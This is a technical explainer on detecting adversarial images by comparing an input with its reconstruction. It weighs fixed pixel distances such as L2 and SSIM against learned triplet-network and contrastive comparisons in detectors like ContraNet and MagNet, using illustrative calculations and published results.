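A label-conditional reconstruction can show a different object from the one in the input, but a pixel distance combines this mismatch with differences in background, position and colour. The table gives the L2 norm of several differences, each taken alone, in an illustrative 32-by-32 colour image.

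| Difference between input and reconstruction | L2 length |
|---|---|
| An attack shifts every value by 8/255 | 1.74 |
| The whole reconstruction is 0.05 too light | 2.77 |
| A digit on a sign changes: 12 pixels differ by 0.5 in each colour | 3.00 |
| One edge from top to bottom, with a contrast of 0.5, is one pixel out of place | 4.90 |
| General error of 0.1 per value | 5.54 |

The changed digit, which might turn a speed limit of 30 into one of 80, adds less to the score than an edge that is one pixel out of place. Added to the general error, it raises the score from 5.54 to 6.30. With the same spread of 1.5, the AUC is 0.64 and the detector catches about 13% of such attacks at a 5% false positive rate. This is better than the 7% for the residue of the attack, but still poor.

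Yuezhang and Wei warn that shifting an image by a single pixel can produce a large L2 distance even though the picture looks the same. The German AI institute appliedAI cites research showing that two images can look alike when such a distance between them is large, and very different when it is small.

L2 detects larger changes of content more easily. If a wrong label makes the generator change 300 of the 1,024 pixels by 0.3 in each colour, the difference has length 9.0 and raises the score from 5.54 to 10.6. L2 would then catch about 96% of the attacks. But a label-conditional generator works from a compressed description of the image, so its clean reconstructions may well be worse. If the general error and its spread both double, the same change gives an AUC of only 0.77, and the detector catches 28% of the attacks. L2's performance with this kind of reconstruction therefore depends heavily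 on how accurately the generator reconstructs the image when the label is right.

SSIM also dilutes small changes, because it averages over patches. If the new digit touches a tenth of the patches and lowers their score from 0.9 to 0.3, the average falls from 0.90 to 0.84. According to appliedAI, FSIM's designers objected that SSIM gives all pixels the same importance. Their later formula relies instead on edges and similar features, which matter more to human vision but still don't identify the object.

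Some experimental support comes from a related task, detecting images unlike anything in the training data. *Enclosing Prototypical Variational Autoencoder for Explainable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) found that an autoencoder trained with squared error produced very blurry reconstructions of both familiar and unfamiliar images. The paper also reports that squared error was generally a worse detection score than a learned measure, but it does not give the squared-error results. The tests did not include attempts to evade the detector, so they are evidence only about the effect of blur.

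### High dimensions and distance concentration

In *MixDefense*, Yang and colleagues reject L2 and cosine distance for another reason, calling such measures "notoriously poor" in high-dimensional space. They cite no source, but the idea resembles a well-known result about databases.

Beyer, Goldstein and colleagues (1999), in *When Is “Nearest Neighbor” Meaningful?*, studied the search for the data point closest to a given query point. Let d_m be the distance between the query and a random data point in m dimensions, and let p be any fixed positive number. They proved that if

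Var[d_m^p] / (E[d_m^p])² → 0 as m grows

then, for every ε > 0,

P[farthest distance ≤ (1 + ε) × nearest distance] → 1

Distance concentration occurs when distances vary less and less relative to their average. All data points then end up about equally far from the query, so the nearest one is hardly nearer than the rest.

The tendency of L2 distances to become relatively similar in high dimensions is easiest to see when the dimensions are independent. A squared L2 distance is a sum of m terms, one per dimension, so its average grows in proportion to m but its standard deviation only in proportion to √m. Two images of static, each with 3,072 random values drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, are about 22.6 apart on average, with a standard deviation of only 0.24. In simulations with a million uniformly distributed points, Beyer and colleagues found that the farthest point was roughly ten million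 times as far away as the nearest in one dimension, but only four times as far in 20 dimensions.

This theorem doesn't fit a reconstruction detector well. It requires a query chosen independently of the data, but a reconstruction is made from the image it is compared with. Beyer and colleagues explicitly exempt approximate matches, where the query is sure to lie close to some data point, though they add that staying within the same small distance gets harder as dimensions increase. The detector also compares one distance with a threshold instead of ranking a large set of candidates.

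Photographs may not meet the condition on the variance either. Durrant and Kabán, in *When Is 'Nearest Neighbor' Meaningful*, proved the converse theorem that, for a large enough sample, distances can concentrate only if their relative variance goes to zero. They also showed that when a few hidden factors influence many dimensions, L2 distances need not concentrate, however many dimensions there are, provided the factors' total contribution grows at least as fast as the number of dimensions. Concentration arises mainly when many dimensions contain only independent noise.

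Pixels in a photograph are far from independent, since changing the lighting or moving an object affects hundreds of them together. Yuezhang and Wei cite an estimate that ImageNet photographs have an intrinsic dimension of only about 45. However, Durrant and Kabán show that the richness of the correlations matters, not just the low dimension. Distances between real images can still lose some contrast. Beyer and colleagues searched about 13,500 images by colour, using 64 numbers to describe each image. For 15% of the queries, at least half of the collection was no more than three times as far away as the nearest image.

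A more basic problem with the argument from high dimensions is that concentration of the clean scores would help the detector. Suppose the reconstruction errors were independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 at each of the 3,072 values. Clean scores would still average 5.54, but their standard deviation would be only 0.07. The attack's increase of 0.27 would be nearly four standard deviations, and the detector would catch about 98% of attacks at a 5% false positive rate. Detection is poor in the earlier example because the scores do not concentrate. Errors within one image are correlated, since an image that is hard to reconstruct tends to have errors in many places, and this produces the spread of 1.5.

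A larger image does not make the perturbation smaller relative to the reconstruction error either. With a fixed change per value, the lengths of both grow with √m, so their ratio stays at 0.31. The theorems therefore lend little support to the claim in *MixDefense*. Its practical advice may still be right, but more likely because reconstructions vary in quality and content is mixed with everything else.

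### How far diffusion models move an image

A stronger reconstructor might solve the first of these problems. Diffusion models are the strongest in common use, and people have often assumed that they "purify" an attacked image by returning it to something close to the original. Yuezhang and Wei tested this assumption by attacking clean images, running the results through a diffusion model, and measuring the distance to the clean original before and after the diffusion step. The table shows their results for PGD attacks on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255.

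| Method | L2 to original, before → after | SSIM with original, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Standard: add noise, then remove it with random steps | 1.08 → 3.64 | 0.965 → 0.796 |
| Removal steps only | 1.15 → 3.08 | 0.965 → 0.837 |
| Removal with deterministic steps | 1.08 → 2.81 | 0.964 → 0.869 |

All three methods increased the image's distance from the original on both measures. In the standard version, the L2 distance more than tripled. On ImageNet, with a budget of 4/255, it rose from about 3.5 to 17.7. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) likewise finds that purifiers rarely restore the clean input, and that diffusion models make strong, structured changes even to clean images, unlike simple filters or JPEG compression.

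Most of this movement occurs even without an attack. When Yuezhang and Wei replaced the attack with random noise of up to 8/255, the final L2 distance was 3.60, against 3.61 to 3.70 for the four attacks. Much of the movement comes from the model's randomness. Repeated runs on the same clean image produced outputs at an average distance of 3.28 from their centre. With the randomness fixed, the radius of a group of slightly different versions of one image shrank from 1.00 to 0.24. The model erases most of the difference between the attacked and the clean image, but it moves both some distance from where they started.

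This combination is awkward for a detector, which never has the clean original and so must use the distance from the reconstruction to the input as its score. As a rough estimate, if the ordinary reconstruction error is 3.60, the attack has length 1.08, and the two are again assumed to be orthogonal, the score rises from 3.60 to 3.76. The distances that Yuezhang and Wei report have a spread of about 0.61, which would give an AUC of about 0.57. This is close to the 0.55 of the invented example, although the reconstructor is much more powerful.

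The estimate applies to this kind of purification, where the designers wanted the classifier to recover the right label and had no reason to keep the pixels close to the input. It doesn't rule out better scores from other uses of a diffusion model, such as the near-perfect scores in *DiffDefense*.

### When a fixed distance is enough

A fixed distance works when the attack raises an image's score by more than the scores of clean images vary. The table varies the L2 example to show when this happens. "Spread" is the standard deviation of the scores, and the last column assumes a 5% false positive rate.

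| Illustrative case | Clean score | Attacked score | Spread | AUC | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget 8/255, error 0.1 per value | 5.54 | 5.81 | 1.5 | 0.55 | 7% |
| Budget 32/255, error 0.1 per value | 5.54 | 8.89 | 1.5 | 0.94 | 72% |
| Budget 8/255, error 0.02 per value | 1.11 | 2.06 | 0.3 | 0.99 | 94% |
| As above, but the reconstructor copies half of the perturbation | 1.11 | 1.41 | 0.3 | 0.76 | 26% |

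Large perturbations are the easiest to detect and may not even require a reconstruction. The noise detector in *MixDefense* applies a fixed formula to the input alone, and Yang and colleagues report an accuracy of at least 97% for perturbations above a certain size. Its accuracy drops sharply for smaller ones.

Simple images also help. An MNIST digit sits on a plain black background, so the reconstructor has little else to get wrong, and Qin and colleagues found that L2 clearly separated reconstructions made from the correct class from those made from other classes. Attackers on MNIST are also usually allowed large perturbations. Shifting all 784 values by 77/255 produces a perturbation of L2 length 8.5, enough to raise a clean score of 2.8 (an error of 0.1 per value) to 8.9. In the *MixDefense* experiments, MagNet matched the full system on MNIST for all but the smallest perturbations, but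 not on CIFAR-10 or GTSRB.

The third way is to improve the reconstructor. The last two rows of the table show that cutting its error to a fifth would turn a useless detector into a good one, but only if the reconstructor still removed the whole perturbation. A model that reproduces fine detail this accurately is likely to reproduce some of the attack too.

A designer can also keep the formula and correct for the difficulty of each image. *AEDR* (2025) does this for another task, identifying which model generated an image. It passes the image through an autoencoder twice and divides the mean squared error of the first pass by that of the second:

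t = L(R(x), x) / L(R(R(x)), R(x))

A hard image should have large errors in both passes, so dividing the first error by the second partly cancels out the difficulty. Suppose an easy clean image has errors of 0.004 and 0.002, and a hard one has errors of 0.010 and 0.005. The ratio is 2 for both. An attack of 8/255 that the first pass removes adds about 0.001 to the first error only, which raises the ratios to 2.5 and 2.2. A threshold of 2.1 would catch both attacks. Judged by the first error alone, the hard clean image (0.010) would look twice as suspicious as the easy attacked one (0.005). Real ratios will vary more, and *AEDR* did not test them on adversarial examples.

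## How a triplet network learns to compare an input with its reconstruction

A designer can also keep a simple formula such as L2 and change the numbers that go into it. A network M turns each image into an embedding, a list of perhaps 128 numbers, and the detector measures the distance between two embeddings instead of two images:

d(M(x), M(y)) = ‖M(x) − M(y)‖₂

If the weights of M are random, this distance is of little use. Metric learning adjusts the weights until images that should match have nearby embeddings and those that should not have distant ones. For a reconstruction detector, a blurry copy of a stop sign should be close to the original, and a sharp image of a speed-limit sign should be far from it.

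### The triplet loss

*Deep metric learning using Triplet network* (Hoffer and Ailon, 2014) trains a network on three images at a time. The anchor x and the positive x⁺ belong to the same class, and the negative x⁻ belongs to a different one. All three pass through the same network, and training moves the anchor's embedding nearer to the positive's than to the negative's.

An older design, the Siamese network, learns from pairs labeled "similar" or "dissimilar". Hoffer and Ailon object that these labels depend on context, since two people count as similar in a collection of random objects but dissimilar in a collection of portraits. A triplet avoids this problem because it specifies only which of two images is closer to the anchor.

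In *MixDefense*, Yang and colleagues use the standard form of the loss:

L = max( d(M(x), M(x⁺)) − d(M(x), M(x⁻)) + margin, 0 )

Suppose the margin is 0.2 and the positive lies 0.4 from the anchor. If the negative lies 0.9 away, the sum is 0.4 − 0.9 + 0.2 = −0.3, which is negative, so the loss is 0. This triplet already meets the requirement and has no effect on the weights. If the negative lies only 0.5 away, the loss is 0.4 − 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.1. The negative is farther from the anchor than the positive, but only by half the margin. Training then moves the positive closer to the anchor and the negative farther away, perhaps to distances of 0.35 and 0.55, where the loss reaches 0.

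Without a margin, the network could reduce the loss to 0 by giving every image the same embedding, because both distances would then be 0. With the margin, this useless solution has a loss of 0.2 on every triplet.

The network can also satisfy the margin just by enlarging its embeddings. Doubling every embedding turns the distances 0.4 and 0.5 into 0.8 and 1.0, which brings the loss to 0 although the network has learned nothing. *FaceNet* (Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin, 2015), a face-recognition system, prevents this by scaling every embedding to length 1. It also squares the distances, which then range from 0 to 4, and sets the margin to 0.2.

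Hoffer and Ailon used no margin. Writing d⁺ and d⁻ for the distances to the positive and the negative, their loss is proportional to the square of

e^(d⁺) / (e^(d⁺) + e^(d⁻))

This fraction is 0.38 for distances of 0.4 and 0.9, and 0.48 for 0.4 and 0.5. It never reaches zero, so even well-ordered triplets still affect the weights. They have no effect in the margin version, so the choice of triplets matters more there.

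### Easy and hard negatives

The table adds a third case to the two above, again with a margin of 0.2.

| Distance to positive | Distance to negative | Loss | Kind of negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.9 | 0 | easy |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | semi-hard |
| 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | hard |

A hard negative is closer to the anchor than the positive is. A semi-hard one is farther away, but by less than the margin. (Usage varies: Xuan, Stylianou and colleagues (2020), in *Hard negative examples are hard, but useful*, call every triplet in the right order "easy".)

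The 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 form about 11 trillion triplets, counting every choice of an anchor, another image of its class and an image of a different class. Most triplets soon become easy and contribute nothing to training. Mining is the search for those that still contribute. Schroff and colleagues searched within batches of about 1,800 faces because searching the whole training set would have been infeasible and they expected mislabelled and badly photographed faces to dominate the results.

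Schroff and colleagues found that training on the hardest negatives could make the network collapse, so that every image received the same embedding. This may happen because collapsing reduces the loss on hard negatives. In the table, the loss is 0.3 for the hard case and 0.1 for the semi-hard case, whereas a collapsed network has a loss of 0.2 on every triplet. Schroff and colleagues switched to semi-hard negatives, for which collapse would increase the loss.

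Xuan and colleagues attribute the failure to how a network learns. Its weights affect all images at once, and similar images tend to move together. If the anchor and a negative have almost the same embedding, a change that moves the anchor towards the positive is likely to move the negative the same way. Scaling the embeddings to a fixed length makes this worse because it cancels much of the push between two points that are already close. When the negative is hard, they therefore ignore the positive and only push the negative away. This improved image search on collections where pictures of the same class vary greatly.

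The evidence on hard negatives is mixed. Xu, Hsieh and colleagues (2022), in *Mathematical Justification of Hard Negative Mining via Isometric Approximation Theorem*, contrast the collapse that Schroff and colleagues saw in batches of thousands with later experiments in batches of 72, where the hardest negatives worked best without causing collapse. Batch size may be part of the reason, since the hardest negative among thousands is usually harder than the hardest among 72.

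Xu and colleagues also proved that training on the hardest negatives is equivalent, up to constant factors, to bringing the network as close as possible to one that orders every triplet correctly. But the proof assumes that the embeddings keep a minimum spread in every direction. As the spread shrinks, one of the constants grows, so the guarantee is weakest when a network is about to collapse.

Triplet training can produce better distances than training an ordinary classifier. In *Trusted Confidence Bounds for Learning Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, Boursinos and Koutsoukos (2020) compared two networks with the same hidden layers on readings from a robot's 24 ultrasound sensors. One learned from triplets, using the farthest positive and all the hard negatives for each anchor, and the other learned to classify. They used the silhouette score to measure how well each network's embeddings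 separated the robot's four possible movements. The score ranges from −1 to 1 and is high when points lie much closer to their own group than to the nearest other group. On held-out data, the triplet network scored 0.46 and the classifier scored 0.17. However, sensor readings are much simpler than photographs, and the system compared new readings with its training data, not with reconstructions.

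The same loss can also make a classifier itself more robust to attacks. *Metric Learning for Adversarial Robustness* (2019) adds it to the classifier's training, with at least one adversarial image in each triplet.

### Wrong labels in place of attacks

For its detector, *MixDefense* forms triplets from images and their reconstructions. The generator must already be trained. For a clean image x with the true label y and some wrong label y′, the triplet consists of

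anchor: x

positive: x⁺ = G(E(x), y)

negative: x⁻ = G(E(x), y′)

where E is the encoder and G the generator. If x shows a stop sign, the positive is the generator's version of that stop sign, and the negative might be its attempt at a speed-limit sign with the same colours and background. When the detector is in use, its score is the distance between the embeddings of the input and of the reconstruction under the predicted label.

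This choice of triplets avoids much of the problem that blur causes for L2. The same generator produces the positive and the negative from the same encoding, so both are likely to be blurry in similar ways, and the network cannot use blur to identify the match. To reduce the loss, it has to use features that change with the label, such as the digits on the sign, rather than errors that both reconstructions share, such as an edge that is one pixel out of place.

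The task also needs far fewer triplets than ordinary metric learning. A CIFAR-10 image has nine wrong labels, so if each triplet contains one photograph and two of its own reconstructions, the training set yields 450,000 triplets instead of 11 trillion. Yang and colleagues say they use all possible combinations according to the labels, which may include triplets that mix different photographs. They also add a hard-sample miner.

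A hard negative here is a reconstruction that looks like the input even though it was made with the wrong label. Many hard negatives are useful, such as a cat redrawn as a dog or a 30 sign redrawn as an 80. But some may be failures of the generator. If the generator did not use the wrong label, the positive and the negative would be almost the same picture, and the loss would stay near the margin however the network was trained. A miner that selects triplets with high losses would keep selecting these cases, much as it would mislabelled faces.

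None of this requires an adversarial example. The justification is that an attack gives the generator almost the same inputs as a wrong label does. For an attacked image x′ = x + δ that the classifier mistakes for y′, the reconstruction is

R(x′) = G(E(x + δ), y′)

If the small perturbation δ hardly changes the encoding, the reconstruction is nearly G(E(x), y′), the negative from training. If δ also hardly changes the embedding of the input, the detection score is close to the distance between the anchor and that negative. The training data can therefore cover every wrong label without including examples from any particular method of attack.

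Both conditions can fail. The encoder and the metric network are also neural networks, and adversarial examples exist because a small change in pixels can cause a large change inside such a network. An attack on the classifier alone isn't designed to move the embeddings in a helpful direction, but training on clean images does nothing to stop them from moving.

In their later tests of ContraNet on CIFAR-10, Yang and colleagues found that the learned comparison deteriorated sharply once the perturbation budget exceeded about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 (26/255). They attributed this to the lack of such distorted images in the training data.

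The choice of wrong labels may also matter. When an attacker accepts any wrong label, the classifier often picks a class that resembles the true one, because it confuses similar classes most easily. If wrong labels are drawn evenly during training, the training data will contain many trucks redrawn as frogs and relatively few cats redrawn as dogs. Mining partly compensates for this.

Finally, a label treated as wrong may actually fit the image. Yang and colleagues expect ContraNet to perform worse on ImageNet, where some photographs fit several labels and others are labelled incorrectly. A photograph of a desk with a laptop on it could then supply a negative that matches it well. Attacks can create the same ambiguity. In one failure case they report, the perturbation had changed a key feature so much that the image resembled the attacker's target class, so the input and its reconstruction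 did look alike.

### A gap is not a threshold

The triplet loss compares distances from the same anchor, whereas a detector compares every image's distance with one threshold. The invented example below shows why this difference matters.

| Photograph | Distance to reconstruction with right label | Distance to reconstruction with wrong label | Loss (margin 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aeroplane in a clear sky | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0 |
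| Frog among leaves | 0.7 | 1.1 | 0 |

The network has ordered both triplets correctly, with twice the required gap, so their loss is zero and training on them would not change the network. But no single threshold works for both photographs, because it would have to be below 0.6 to catch an attack on the aeroplane and at least 0.7 to accept the clean frog.

The same problem made L2 unreliable, because clean images differed more from one another than an attack changed them. Adding triplets that mix photographs doesn't remove it, because no triplet compares the frog's distance to its positive with the aeroplane's distance to its negative. In practice, training probably narrows the spread, since every active triplet pulls a positive towards its anchor, but the loss doesn't require it.

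Hoffer and Ailon saw an advantage in triplet networks not needing a fixed boundary between similar and dissimilar pairs, but a detector still needs one. FaceNet also needs one to determine whether two photographs show the same person. Schroff and colleagues illustrate this with a few difficult pairs of faces that a single threshold of 1.1 on the squared distance classifies correctly. With reconstructions, the boundary also has to work both for images that are easy for the generator to reconstruct and for images that are hard.

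### From a distance to a verdict

In the 2022 version of ContraNet, Yang and colleagues instead form triplets by class, as Hoffer and Ailon did, so that the network learns to give images similar embeddings only if they belong to the same class. They train separate feature extractors for real photographs (F_real) and reconstructions (F_syn), because the two kinds of image have slightly different statistics.

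The detector joins their outputs into one list,

e = [F_real(x), F_syn(R(x))]

which contains 2,560 numbers. A small classifier with three layers then reduces them to 512, to 64 and finally to two, one for "similar" and one for "dissimilar". A standard function, softmax, turns these two numbers into probabilities that add up to 1.

Training uses the same kinds of pair as before. A photograph counts as similar to its reconstruction under the true label and dissimilar to a reconstruction under a wrong label. The loss is now cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct answer. If the outputs are 2 for "dissimilar" and 0 for "similar", the probability of "dissimilar" is e² / (e² + 1) ≈ 0.88. The loss is then −ln 0.88 ≈ 0.13 if the label was wrong, and −ln 0.12 ≈ 2.13 if it was right.

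Cross-entropy is calculated for each pair separately, which puts all pairs on a common scale. The network has to score the frog and its good reconstruction as similar, and the aeroplane and its bad one as dissimilar, however it scores other pairs containing either photograph. This objective is therefore closer to what a detector with a single threshold needs, although the *MixDefense* and ContraNet papers don't compare the two losses with everything else held equal.

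This last stage of training also adjusts both feature extractors, now without the triplet loss. Training on triplets gives the extractors a starting point, but the final network might not preserve the distances they learned.

Yang and colleagues also add images attacked with PGD to the training data to make the comparison more robust. This addresses a gap in the wrong-label method, which does not train the network on inputs that contain an actual perturbation. But the designers then have to choose an attack to train on, and the detector may come to rely partly on traces that PGD leaves.

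Because the triplets are based on class, F_real learns to separate photographs by what they show. If F_syn learns to separate reconstructions by the label that produced them, it mainly recovers the classifier's prediction, which the detector already has. The final layers could then work by checking whether the class in the photograph agrees with the predicted label, much as a second classifier would. The reconstruction might still contribute details that the label lacks, such as the pose or colour to expect. A test that replaced the reconstruction with the label alone would help to settle this. The ablation study in the ContraNet paper instead separates the learned comparison from the detector's two other checks.

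One of those checks is SSIM. The other is a discriminator separate from the two that help train the generator. It receives the reconstruction and the predicted label, but not the input, and learns to tell reconstructions made with true labels from those made with wrong ones. Yang and colleagues reason that a label contradicting the encoding tends to produce an unrealistic reconstruction. The detector rejects an input if any of the three checks fails.

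### What makes a function a metric

Yang and colleagues call their comparison network a "Deep Metric Model". In mathematics, a function d is a metric only if it meets these conditions for all x, y and z:

- d(x, y) ≥ 0, and d(x, y) = 0 exactly when x = y
- d(x, y) = d(y, x)
- d(x, z) ≤ d(x, y) + d(y, z)

The last metric axiom is the triangle inequality, which requires that the distance from x to z is never greater than the distance from x to y plus the distance from y to z. L2 distance between pixels satisfies all the metric axioms.

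L2 distance between embeddings is almost a metric. It is symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality, because it is an ordinary distance between the points M(x) and M(y). But it is zero for two different images that have the same embedding, which makes it a pseudometric. Xu and colleagues allow for this case in their proof. It is unavoidable with small embeddings. A CIFAR-10 image contains 24,576 bits, while an embedding of 128 32-bit numbers contains only 4,096, so many images must share an embedding. This departure from the definition of a metric is useful for a detector, because a good comparison should treat a photograph and a slightly blurred copy as nearly the same.

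*MixDefense* also allows cosine distance between embeddings, which can violate the triangle inequality. For three embeddings at angles of 0°, 45° and 90°, the score 1 − cos is 0.29 for each neighbouring pair but 1 for the outer pair, which is more than the other two scores combined. FaceNet's squared distance can violate the inequality in the same way. This doesn't affect thresholding, because for embeddings of length 1 all of these scores put pairs in the same order as L2 distance does.

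ContraNet's verdict departs much further from the definition. Take the probability of "dissimilar" as the distance:

- Softmax never returns exactly 0, so even an image compared with itself has a positive distance.
- Swapping the two images sends the photograph through F_syn and the reconstruction through F_real, which generally changes the answer.
- Nothing in the training prevents the network from assigning 0.1 to x and y, 0.1 to y and z, and 0.9 to x and z.

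A detector can work without these properties as long as its score is usually higher for mismatched pairs than for matched ones. Symmetry is unnecessary because the detector always compares a photograph with a reconstruction. Separate extractors are suitable because these two kinds of image differ systematically.

The triangle inequality does have one use that ContraNet gives up. With L2 distance between embeddings, the score of an attacked image x′ satisfies

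d(M(x′), M(R(x′))) ≥ d(M(x), M(x⁻)) − d(M(x), M(x′)) − d(M(x⁻), M(R(x′)))

where x⁻ is again the clean image's reconstruction under the wrong label. Suppose that x and x⁻ are 0.9 apart and that the attack moves each embedding by at most 0.1. The score is then at least 0.7, and a threshold of 0.6 is certain to catch the attack. With ContraNet's classifier, the effect of the same two movements depends on the weights in its three layers and could be much larger. The guarantee is a limited one in any case, because it says nothing about how far a small change in the pixels can move an embedding.

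### A comparison trained on attacked images

*Securing Visually-Aware Recommender Systems* (Yin, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents a learned comparison for a setting without class labels. An online shop's recommender system may use product photographs to predict what a customer will like, and a seller could slightly alter a photograph to change a product's ranking. The system outputs a preference score instead of a class, so a generator has no predicted label to work from. The reconstructor is a denoiser meant to return a clean copy of the photograph.

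The detector computes embeddings of the input and the denoised copy, and flags the input if the Euclidean distance (another name for L2) between them exceeds 0.2. The embeddings come from ResNet50, a standard image network, followed by two small layers. (The paper gives their size as 128 numbers in one place and 2,048 in another.)

Training uses four versions of each photograph: clean, attacked, denoised from clean, and denoised from attacked. The attacked version should be far from the other three, and those three should be close to one another. This makes three positive and three negative pairs. The contrastive loss is

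L = −ln( P / (P + N) )

where P is the sum of exp(cos/τ) over the positive pairs and N is the same sum over the negative pairs. Here cos is the cosine similarity of two embeddings, and τ is a constant that controls how strongly differences in similarity count. Suppose τ is 0.5, with similarities of 0.9 for the positive pairs and 0.1 for the negative ones. Then P / (P + N) is 0.83 and the loss is 0.18. If all six similarities were equal, as in a collapsed network, the loss would be ln 2 ≈ 0.69.

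Training therefore adjusts the angles between embeddings, but the detector applies its threshold to the distances between them. The two measures are equivalent if every embedding has length 1, in which case a distance of 0.2 corresponds to a cosine similarity of 0.98. Yin and colleagues' formula for the embedding doesn't include scaling to length 1. Without that scaling, two embeddings that point in the same direction but have lengths 1 and 1.5 would be 0.5 apart and would trigger an alarm, even though they are a perfect match under the loss. Yin and colleagues chose the threshold using the distances for both clean and attacked images. This may compensate for some of the mismatch, but it also makes the threshold depend on examples of attacks.

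The loss pushes an attacked photograph away from its clean original, even though both show the same shirt and differ only by the perturbation. The encoder therefore has to become sensitive to the faint traces that an attack leaves. In *MixDefense*, the network should instead ignore such traces and respond to a change of content.

An encoder could satisfy all six pairs by recognising these traces in the input alone, using the denoised copy only as an example of a clean image. A plot of the embeddings is consistent with this, because clean and denoised images lie together, while images attacked with PGD or FGSM (a simpler, single-step attack) lie elsewhere. If that is how the detector works, its success depends on future attacks leaving similar traces.

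The detection network trained only on FGSM with a budget of 16/255, but it classified 94.6% of images correctly when the attack was PGD with the same budget. The denoiser, however, had already trained on both attacks. The detection network also does more than respond to noise. When Yin and colleagues included clean images with strong random noise in one test, its accuracy was 95.2%, compared with 72.1% for an earlier detector, ADDITION.

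Detection still depends heavily on the denoiser. One loss in the denoiser's training compares the pixels of the denoised and clean photographs, and another, the "perceptual" loss, compares their ResNet50 features. Without the perceptual loss, detection accuracy in the PGD test fell from 94.6% to 85.2%. The detection network also helps the denoiser, because the two can train together. When Yin and colleagues removed the detection network and its contrastive loss, the recommender placed the right product in its top ten in 16.6% of attacked cases, down from 27.2%.

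## What the measurements show about learned and fixed distances

ContraNet applies both a trained comparison network and SSIM to the same reconstructions, so testing them separately is close to a direct comparison of a learned and a fixed measure. All the attacks in this section are detector-unaware, and ContraNet performs considerably worse against adaptive attacks.

### ContraNet's checks tested separately

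Yang and colleagues attacked CIFAR-10 images with PGD at a range of budgets and recorded how many each of the detector's three checks caught. At budgets of 0.03 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1 (about 8/255 to 18/255), the learned comparison alone caught more than 90%. Its detection rate fell sharply above 0.1. Between 0.1 and 0.2, the discriminator, which judges whether a reconstruction looks realistic for the predicted label, partly compensated for this drop.

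SSIM added almost nothing at a false positive limit of 5%. When Yang and colleagues relaxed the limit to 8%, it detected about 40% of attacked images at a perturbation budget of 0.2 and 80% at 0.5. Both budgets are very large, and 0.5 is enough to turn a mid-grey pixel black or white.

The learned comparison therefore made nearly all the detections at perturbation budgets small enough to hide an attack. But the test was uneven, because the three checks seem to share a single false positive limit. Yang and colleagues found that SSIM had almost no effect on accuracy for clean images at the 5% setting, so its threshold must have been lenient enough to accept nearly all of them. Such a threshold also accepts most attacked images. If the limit allows 500 false alarms in 10,000 clean images, the learned comparison might account for 490, leaving only ten for SSIM. It is unknown how many attacks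 SSIM would catch if it were allowed all 500.

The learned comparison was also trained on images attacked with PGD, the attack used in the ablation, but this seems to matter less. With all three checks active and a budget of 8/255, ContraNet detected 92.6% of PGD attacks on CIFAR-10 and 92.5% of Carlini-Wagner attacks, which search for a wrong label quite differently. Detection at this budget depends mainly on the learned comparison, so that comparison must have detected more than the traces that PGD leaves.

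The generator's training rewards a high SSIM between a clean image and its reconstruction, which should have helped SSIM by making clean images score well. SSIM still contributed little at small budgets, although the lenient threshold makes it hard to tell how much of this is due to SSIM itself.

The earlier version of ContraNet, in *MixDefense*, is closer to a pure test of a triplet network because it thresholds a distance between embeddings and has no SSIM check. Yang and colleagues tested it on equal numbers of clean and attacked images. Its accuracy was at least 85% for small L-infinity perturbations, and averaged above 90% for small L2 ones across MNIST, CIFAR-10 and GTSRB. For comparison, a detector that caught 75% of attacks at a 5% false positive rate would have an accuracy of 85%. These results show that a triplet distance can work, but not that it works better than L2 would on the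 same images.

### Whole systems side by side

The ContraNet paper also compares complete detectors. On CIFAR-10 under PGD, with a 5% false positive limit, ContraNet detected 92.6% of attacks and MagNet 76.7%. The gap was wider for BIM, which is like PGD but starts from the clean image instead of a random point near it (93.6% against 63.8%). It was narrower for EAD, which searches for an attack with a small total change (89.1% against 78.6%).

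ContraNet's lead depends on how many false positives the operator will accept. The table gives the robust accuracy that Yang and colleagues report for CIFAR-10 at two false positive limits.

| Attack | ContraNet, 5% limit | MagNet, 5% limit | ContraNet, 3% limit | MagNet, 3% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 90.6% | 74.1% | 81.6% | 72.6% |
| BIM | 91.5% | 61.4% | 81.3% | 59.9% |
| EAD | 86.6% | 75.4% | 74.1% | 73.2% |
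| Carlini-Wagner | 89.5% | 82.8% | 78.4% | 81.3% |

When the false-alarm limit is 3%, MagNet detects more Carlini-Wagner attacks than ContraNet and almost as many EAD attacks. Lowering the limit from 5% to 3% reduces ContraNet's detection rate by 9 to 12 percentage points, but MagNet's by only about two. Many attacked images must therefore score just above ContraNet's 5% threshold, in a range that also contains 2% of the clean images. MagNet misses more attacks at the 5% limit, but most of those it catches score far from the threshold. At a 1% limit, MagNet might also overtake ContraNet on EAD, but Yang and colleagues do not report results for a limit that strict.

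The drop occurs mostly on CIFAR-10. On the GTSRB traffic signs, ContraNet's robust accuracy under PGD falls only from 97.6% to 95.1%. Traffic signs have standard designs, so the generator's clean reconstructions are probably more consistent.

Some of the published figures are unusable. In the ContraNet paper's table of detection rates, several entries for rival detectors are higher at the 3% limit than at the 5% limit, which is impossible if the only change is a stricter threshold. For one of these entries, MagNet's detection rate for the Carlini-Wagner attack on CIFAR-10, the value at the 5% limit is identical to MagNet's robust accuracy in another table, which suggests a copying error. The robust accuracy table has similar contradictions for Trapdoor and Feature Squeezing, but none for ContraNet or MagNet.

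The two tables are also inconsistent for ContraNet under PGD, where its robust accuracy is 90.6% and its detection rate is 92.6%. Robust accuracy cannot be lower than the detection rate on the same attacked images, because failed attacks also count towards it. Yang and colleagues may have calculated the two figures from different sets of images. Differences of two or three points between systems, including MagNet's advantage at the 3% limit, are therefore too small to rely on.

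All of these detectors also reject some clean images. The CIFAR-10 classifier labels 95.5% of clean images correctly on its own. If rejecting a mislabelled image again counts as correct, 92.0% of decisions at the 5% limit were correct with ContraNet, 91.4% with Feature Squeezing and 88.3% with MagNet. On MNIST, ContraNet's 95.6% is well below the 99.8% of the classifier alone, because the classifier makes too few mistakes for the detector's correct rejections to offset its false alarms.

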